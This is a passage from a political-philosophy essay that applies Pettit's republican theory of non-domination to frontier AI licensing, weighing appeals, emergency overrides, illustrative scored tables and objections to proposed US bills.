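The statute needs an appeal to a body independent of the licensor. That body would decide whether the applicant met the criteria. If it asked instead whether refusing the applicant would reduce domination overall, the discretion to make that judgment would only move from one set of officials to another. Appeals also have to be quick, because a few months' delay can make a model obsolete and the licensor could otherwise win by waiting.

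Expiry follows from choosing rules by comparing their effects. Nobody has good evidence yet about what frontier licensing does, so the first statute will probably get some rules wrong. If its powers lapse after a few years, the legislature has to compare the effects again with better evidence, and the licensor cannot just outlast its critics. The argument does not settle whether the term should be three years or seven. A short term may leave the country without protection during a political deadlock, while a long one lets the industry and the licensor grow too comfortable with each other.

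The statute should also deny the licensor any power to favour a firm. The licensor could grant no individual exemptions, and any condition it imposed would have to apply to every applicant whose system posed the same risk. As with the two offenders in Ashworth and von Hirsch's example, a rich laboratory with a charming chief executive and a large compliance department will look more reassuring than a surly start-up with a less dangerous model. An official allowed to respond to reassurance case by case will tend to treat the start-up more harshly. Firms that depend on the licensor's favours also have a reason to do favours in return.

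### The emergency override

Most drafters would want an exception for emergencies. Suppose the licensor learns that a model about to go on sale can help people make a new pathogen, and the ordinary procedure takes a month. An emergency override would let the licensor stop the release at once, without published criteria or a prior hearing. This is the hard case for firm rules because the evidence may be secret, the situation may have no precedent, and the stakes may be large enough to outweigh almost any loss of the security that firm rules provide.

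Pettit's theory of freedom leaves some room for emergency powers. In his lecture in Derpmann and Schweikard's volume, he says that people's freedom has to be secure only in circumstances where the reasons for protecting it outweigh competing concerns. He says you could hardly complain of being unfree merely because others would interfere if they had good reason to. So an office that could stop a release only in a real emergency would not dominate developers just by having that power.

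An exception for "real" emergencies is hard to limit if the licensor decides both whether there is an emergency and what to do about it. It can then set aside its published criteria in any case it is willing to call an emergency. So a state that wants little domination has to ask who else must agree to an exception, and how soon.

A rough test is to compare p × B with S + f × H. p is the chance that, during the life of the statute, an emergency arises that only the override could stop, and B is the domination that stopping it would prevent. S is the standing domination that comes from the office merely holding the override, f is the expected number of false alarms, and H is the domination each false alarm adds, for instance when a temporary order drags on.

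| Invented figures | Gain (p × B) | Cost (S + f × H) | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office decides alone | 2% × 400 = 8 | 5 + 2 × 1 = 7 | +1 |
| Order lapses unless a judge confirms it within three days | 2% × 400 = 8 | 2 + 2 × 0.2 = 2.4 | +5.6 |
| Same judicial check, smaller danger | 2% × 100 = 2 | 2 + 2 × 0.2 = 2.4 | −0.4 |

With these figures, the judge's confirmation matters more than whether the statute has an override, and if the danger is small enough, the statute is better without an override. Confirmation after the event causes little delay, because the office can act first. But it requires judges who can see classified evidence and are willing to say no. If they always defer, the figures in the second row of the table become the same as those in the first.

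This design would also fail in some emergencies, for example if the judge wrongly refused to confirm an order and the release would do irreversible harm. Using Pettit's distinction between a criterion and a guideline, a promoter might hold that an official who defied the judge could be right by the criterion, but that a rule permitting such acts could still be a bad one, because officials would invoke it wrongly more often than rightly. The statute could then keep the ban without exceptions, and an official who broke it would be expected to do so openly and answer for it in court. That arrangement works only while she risks punishment. If courts or legislatures routinely forgave officials who claimed an emergency, the licensor would in practice have the override that the statute denied it.

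## Which objections to AI licensing hold whatever the results

Opponents of AI licensing sometimes say they object on principle, whatever the results. One may mean that licensing would be wrong even if officials always decided fairly, and another that it would be wrong even if it saved a million lives. Whether they can hold these positions depends on which result they are setting aside and on whether non-domination is a goal or a constraint.

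### Four results an objection can set aside

To find out what an objection depends on, take a licensor against whom it succeeds, change one fact in the licensor's favour, leave everything else alone and see whether it still succeeds. The objection is independent of:

1. use, if it stands however fairly the licensor exercises its power;
2. risk, if it stands however unlikely the licensor is to abuse that power;
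3. benefits, if it stands however much safety or welfare the licence brings;
4. the total, if it stands even when the licence reduces total domination.

By definition, people can be dominated by someone who never uses the power they hold over them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Frederick Douglass, a former slave: "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated". A government that treats non-domination as a goal assesses the power a licensor holds, so a year of fair decisions doesn't change the assessment. A government that treats it as a constraint violates that constraint by creating the licensing office, before the office decides anything.

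Independence of risk follows in much the same way, since people remain in someone's power even when the chance of interference is almost nil. But officials can abuse their power to gain more of it, for instance by using their hold over developers to keep a president in office. A government that treats non-domination as a goal counts the chance of this as expected future domination, so better safeguards against it would lower the expected total. If non-domination is a goal, an objector can therefore ignore the risk of abuse only if the power the office already has is enough to justify the objection.

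It is harder to defend the claim that an objection to licensing holds however large the benefits. If non-domination is one value among several, a large enough gain in safety outweighs the domination that a licensor causes. A priority rule blocks this, because it uses safety only to choose between arrangements with equal domination. But a government that followed the rule strictly would have to reject a licensing scheme that prevented an engineered epidemic if the scheme raised total domination even slightly. Pettit's practical reason for giving non-domination priority is that promoting it usually brings other goods too, which doesn't support rejecting the scheme when doing so sacrifices safety. Someone who accepts an absolute constraint against domination would have to let the epidemic happen or adopt a threshold that counts lives as well as domination.

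If non-domination is simply a goal, any objection to licensing based on it depends on whether licensing reduces total domination. The licensor's power over developers counts against licensing, but only as part of that total. If non-domination is a constraint, the objection to that power holds whatever the results, because the state may not dominate people even to end more domination elsewhere.

The objection also holds, up to a point, under Pettit's separate requirement of legitimacy. If total domination falls because private firms have less power over people, the state's power over its citizens still needs its own justification. But the total might fall because the licensor prevents something worse within the state, such as an army with an unsupervised AI laboratory. One uncontrolled public power would then replace another, and the objector would need to treat non-domination as a constraint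 to rule out the exchange.

### One agency and five verdicts

Suppose that private domination by AI developers and cloud companies scores 100. At first, the legislature can choose only between no agency and one that grants, refuses and withdraws licences as it sees fit, without giving reasons or allowing appeals. By threatening to withhold licences, the agency would make developers treat customers and workers better and would cut private domination to 50. Its own power over developers, and through them over users, would add 20, so total domination would fall from 100 to 70.

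The table gives each position's verdict, and then its verdict if the agency is open to appeal and popular control. In the second case, private domination still falls to 50, and I, the score for the agency's own power, is either 0 or 5. All the figures are invented.

| Position | Agency that nobody can review | Controlled agency, if I = 0 | Controlled agency, if I = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising goal | Create it (70 against 100) | Create it (50) | Create it (55) |
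| Goal with firm rules | Refuse, if a firm ban on unreviewable agencies leaves less domination over time | Create it | Create it, if the rules allow the discretion that remains |
| Pettit's later theory | Society becomes more just, but the agency's power is illegitimate | Create it | Society becomes more just, and the agency's power is legitimate as far as citizens control it |
| Absolute constraint | Refuse | The constraint does not forbid it | Refuse, unless the constraint tolerates some loosely controlled power |
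| Constraint with a threshold | Refuse, unless ending 50 points of private domination passes the threshold | The constraint does not forbid it | Refuse, with the same exception |

The verdicts on the unreviewable agency would stay the same if it had an excellent record or incorruptible officials. But if the agency's own power scored 60 instead of 20, the total would rise to 110, and a maximiser would reject the agency too. So the simplest goal and the constraint disagree only about agencies that remove more domination than they create.

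A government that pursues the goal through firm rules would decide whether to accept this agency by asking which general policy would leave less domination, a ban on unreviewable agencies that applies even when a particular one looks worthwhile, or a practice of making exceptions. If legislators often misjudge such agencies, or if exceptions multiply, the ban is better and they should keep to it here. If exceptions were rare and hard to abuse, the ban might leave more domination than allowing them would.

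Pettit's later theory treats justice and legitimacy as separate standards. Halving private domination makes relations between citizens more just, but the agency's power as it stands is still clearly illegitimate. The theory gives less guidance on whether a legislature with no third option must do without the agency until it can build better controls, since one unchecked agency may reduce the state's legitimacy only somewhat.

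### If courts and voters control the agency

Once the agency has to answer to courts and voters, a maximiser needs to know only how much domination remains, and with these numbers even 20 points was not enough to make them reject the licence. People who hold the other positions have to decide whether the agency dominates anyone at all, or does so enough to matter. An objector and a defender who share every principle could still disagree about that.

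Pettit distinguishes a state's discriminatory power to treat like cases differently from its discretionary power to choose which uniform laws to impose on everyone. A court that holds a licensing agency to its published criteria limits discrimination, but it does little to stop the agency from writing criteria that only a very large company could meet and applying them consistently to everyone. Preventing that requires some control over the criteria, through elections, legislative oversight and public challenge. Pettit would insist on that control, though Lovett might accept an agency without it.

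The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three common republican requirements for control over officials. Officials must give reasons and open them to public debate, rather than rely on their technical expertise. Everyone must have an equal opportunity to object. Impartial forums must hear the objections, although republicans disagree about whether courts should have strong powers to strike down laws. In AI licensing, the equal-opportunity requirement seems the most likely to fail. If an appeal costs several million dollars and takes a year, a technology giant can hold the agency to its criteria but a start-up with five employees cannot. The agency might then dominate the start-up but not the giant.

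Pettit's tough-luck test is whether people who lose under a system have reason to blame bad luck rather than hostility. A system can pass even when an official dislikes the applicant, as long as it would have produced the same decision when working properly. Suppose a founder leaves her models on an unprotected server. Any competent licensor would turn her down, so the official's dislike makes no difference. But if the criterion is "an adequate safety culture", the official could have decided either way, and the founder can't tell bad luck from ill will.

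If the controls are good enough, no position can object to the licence on grounds of domination. Opponents can still object to the cost, the delay or the options developers lose, but they need values other than non-domination to support those objections. If some domination remains, an absolute constraint against any domination forbids the licence. It also forbids almost every other public office, because no set of rules covers every case and officials have to use judgement. Defenders of the constraint therefore have to say how much control is enough, and their standard has to permit ordinary offices such as food inspection.

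Current bills do not settle this dispute. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies would need the department's authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models and its approval before deploying them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department could also order a dangerous system to be disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled. The House version generally counts a system as advanced if its training used at least 10²⁵ calculations, as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports, but the department's secretary would adjust that threshold every year. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission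 to Train AI Models*, describes this as total authority to define "advanced" AI. Both versions were still in committee in November.

The secretary would dominate developers if she could set the threshold and refuse authorisation without answering to anyone. This objection would be much weaker if courts could review her refusals and Congress could readily reverse her threshold. The bill's temporary pause raises the same issue. According to The Standard, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system until the department was fully staffed and had made its safety rules. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts vacant, so control over its end date matters as much as control over the licences that follow.

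Anthropic's draft bill is closer to the controlled agency, since the Commerce Department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports that independent evaluators under the department would determine whether the conditions for halting a model existed, and that AI laboratories might pay the evaluators' salaries. Requiring a judge's approval protects developers from officials, but paying the evaluators this way could make them dependent on developers. Someone worried about domination might therefore accept the bill's limits on the state but object that it gives private companies too much influence over their own supervision.

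### What an objector has to prove

A critic who objects to a licensor on grounds of domination has to show that its power is unchecked or badly checked. The evidence is in the statute, the cost of an appeal, and how often courts and legislators have overruled similar offices. A licensor's good record does not refute the objection. What else the critic has to prove depends on her view of non-domination.

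If she treats non-domination as a goal, she has to compare arrangements. In the example, the unreviewable agency beats no licence by 30 points. She could argue that the agency's own power should score more than 50, or that private domination would fall only to 81, but either way she would be disputing estimates that nobody can make with much confidence. Proposing another arrangement with a total below 70, most obviously a controlled agency, is usually easier. If she gives non-domination no priority over safety, she also has to say how much safety she would give up for a smaller total.

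On this reading, leaving private power alone needs defending as much as licensing does, because it is also one of the arrangements. In the example it scores 100. As Pettit holds, people who suffer private domination can direct their complaint to the state, so a legislator who votes against the licence owes an answer to the developers' customers as well as to the developers.

Someone who defends firm rules needs evidence about a whole class of offices, not proof that this particular agency would increase total domination. She could show, for example, that officials exempt from review have abused other permits, or that legislators have been bad at predicting which exemptions were safe. But her rule also leaves private domination in place in cases like this one, and she has to defend that too.

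An objector who argues that a licensing agency would be illegitimate has to show that citizens do not share equally in controlling its power. She does not need to estimate how licensing would affect total domination. However, her argument does not support leaving private power alone, because private domination remains unjust whether or not the agency is legitimate. If her objection succeeds, the country needs a better-controlled licensor or some other remedy.

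An objection based on a constraint needs the least evidence and the most philosophical argument. The objector has to explain why the state may not dominate one person to free several, and why the constraint covers the kind of power the agency would hold. If the constraint restricts only the state's own conduct, she does not have to defend leaving private power alone. But on Forst's and Kolodny's views, the state must also protect people from private domination. An objector who agrees has to identify permissible ways of doing that, such as requiring developers to give notice before they withdraw a model. If her constraint gives way above some threshold, she also needs an estimate good enough to show that the licence would prevent too little domination to reach it.

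Objectors can easily combine the advantages of several readings without accepting the burdens of any. One might call licensing wrong in principle and then, when asked about businesses at a developer's mercy, answer that competition will protect them. The two claims are consistent, but the second is a prediction that could prove false without undermining the first.

### Whether a complaint that can be outweighed is worth making

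If non-domination is a goal, the objection that a licensor dominates people counts against licensing, but a large enough reduction in private domination outweighs it. A defender of licensing may conclude that the objection is hardly worth making. It applies equally to restaurant inspectors, since every public office has some discretion that nobody fully controls. The government could accept the objection and change nothing.

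The complaint is strongest, though, where the power affects a person's basic liberties. An inspector who can delay the opening of a second dining room has much less power over anyone's life than an official who can stop a researcher from publishing or end her career.

A complaint that is outweighed can also lead people to change an arrangement they all want to keep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the objection that freedom from unchecked power can't always be good, because parents have such power over children and family life is still valuable. The entry replies that a relationship can be valuable as a whole without every part of it being valuable. The law gave children rights because this reduced their parents' arbitrary power, and families were better for it, though nobody had shown that children would be better off without parents, or needed to.

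The licensing example works the same way. Even with its 20 points of domination, the unreviewable agency is better than no licence, since its total is 70 rather than 100. But those 20 points make it worse than a controlled agency with a total of 55, so a maximiser who ignored the complaint because it could be outweighed would choose the wrong agency. Defenders of the unreviewable version can answer that review would make the agency slower and less effective. But their version would leave people less dominated only if review wiped out more than 15 of the 50 points by which the agency reduces private domination. To answer the complaint, they therefore need evidence of how much less effective review would make the agency, which they might otherwise never have to produce.

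Even when the evidence supports the government, people under the agency's power still have a complaint. They can ask the government to justify the lack of an appeal and to reconsider it when circumstances change. They can also ask for remedies, such as compensation for wrongful refusals or an outside inspector who can see the agency's files. These demands can be reasonable even if the government has done nothing blameworthy. Pettit warns against turning every complaint about domination into an indictment, because that makes politics about censuring wrongdoers when it should be about understanding and rebuilding institutions.

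In his chapter on legitimacy, Pettit says that a more or less legitimate state ought to give citizens ways to contest its laws, and that citizens who contest them ought to work within the system. Civil disobedience counts as working within it. A citizen can publicly break the law she objects to and not protest her punishment, or break another law and explain why. The second method is safer for a developer who thinks the refusal of a licence unjust, because she can protest by blocking the road outside the licensing office instead of releasing a model that might be dangerous.

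Even so, the complaint cannot rule out a licence that leaves people less dominated than any alternative would. An objector who wants to rule out such a licence has to argue that non-domination is a constraint rather than a goal.

### Classifying a published objection

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, answers a white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models and mechanisms for enforcing them, including licences. He believes the proposals could make AI more dangerous, and most of his case consists of predictions:

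- Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never cause harm, so regulators will let the public use only restricted services. The few companies with access to the full models will gain enormous power over everyone else.
- Licensing will not prevent misuse, because people can steal and copy models or train them on thousands of linked home computers.
- Enforcing limits on training would require surveillance of people's personal computers.
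- Licensing will open an easy path to regulatory capture.

The predictions about company power and surveillance concern total domination, the one about copying concerns safety, and the one about capture concerns the risk of abuse. If any of these predictions is false, that part of the objection fails. The prediction about company power is hard to test because much concentration has happened without licensing. Epoch AI's figures on who owns AI computing power describe a market in which developers needed no licence.

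One of Howard's objections is to "an undemocratic licensing board having the final say" over who may build the most powerful technology on the planet. Because this is an objection to the power itself, it would hold even if the board made only wise decisions and had no chance of being captured. Howard presents it as part of his argument about capture, but it does not depend on that argument.

Howard's complaint that a licensing board would be undemocratic and have the final say is also about design. A right of appeal would take away the board's final say, and popular control would make it less undemocratic. Licensing with both changes would avoid the complaint, but all four predictions would still need testing. If the board stayed as Howard describes it, his complaint would hold whatever the results only if he also accepted non-domination as a constraint or had a separate test of legitimacy.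 His essay suggests that the complaint depends on results, since he warns against "a cure which is worse than the disease", and judging that requires comparing results.

Howard wants to limit private power, so he takes on much of the burden that the goal reading imposes. He wants governments to regulate high-risk uses of AI, make the people responsible for harm liable, and require disclosure when anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. He also favours open models, which would give outsiders the access he thinks licensing would reserve for a few companies. A republican could accept most of this programme but would have to reject one of his arguments for it, that developing a model cannot be harmful because models cause no harm until somebody uses them. Howard himself fears what companies could do with exclusive access to powerful models. If that access gives them unchecked power over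 other people, the companies dominate those people before anyone uses that power against them.

The title of another essay, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, states an objection that depends on results. The essay also says that the lobbying for licensing can itself be seen as regulatory capture, which is an objection to where the law comes from. If the companies that a law is supposed to restrain have written it, citizens have not shared equally in controlling it. On Pettit's later theory, this would remain a complaint even if the law worked well.

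Objections to the Sanders and Casar bill are similarly mixed. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill bans any system with a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. One of the six listed traits is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The sponsors have said today's models can automate research, so the magazine concludes that the bill would outlaw what frontier laboratories already build. It adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

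A republican could restate the complaint about vague terms as a complaint about power. If a law carries prison sentences and could be read to cover every leading laboratory, whoever decides which laboratory to prosecute has power over all of them. This objection holds whether or not that power is used and however large the risks from AI are. Clearer definitions or close judicial control would answer it.

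Reason also complains that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Republicans can't accept that as a general principle, because they object to a master for what he could do, but they can accept a narrower version. A company that can already cut off thousands of businesses at will has power over them now, and the law may remove that power without waiting for the company to use it. A superintelligence does not exist yet, so the republican case for banning systems with a trait that might one day lead to one depends on an estimate of the odds that it will.
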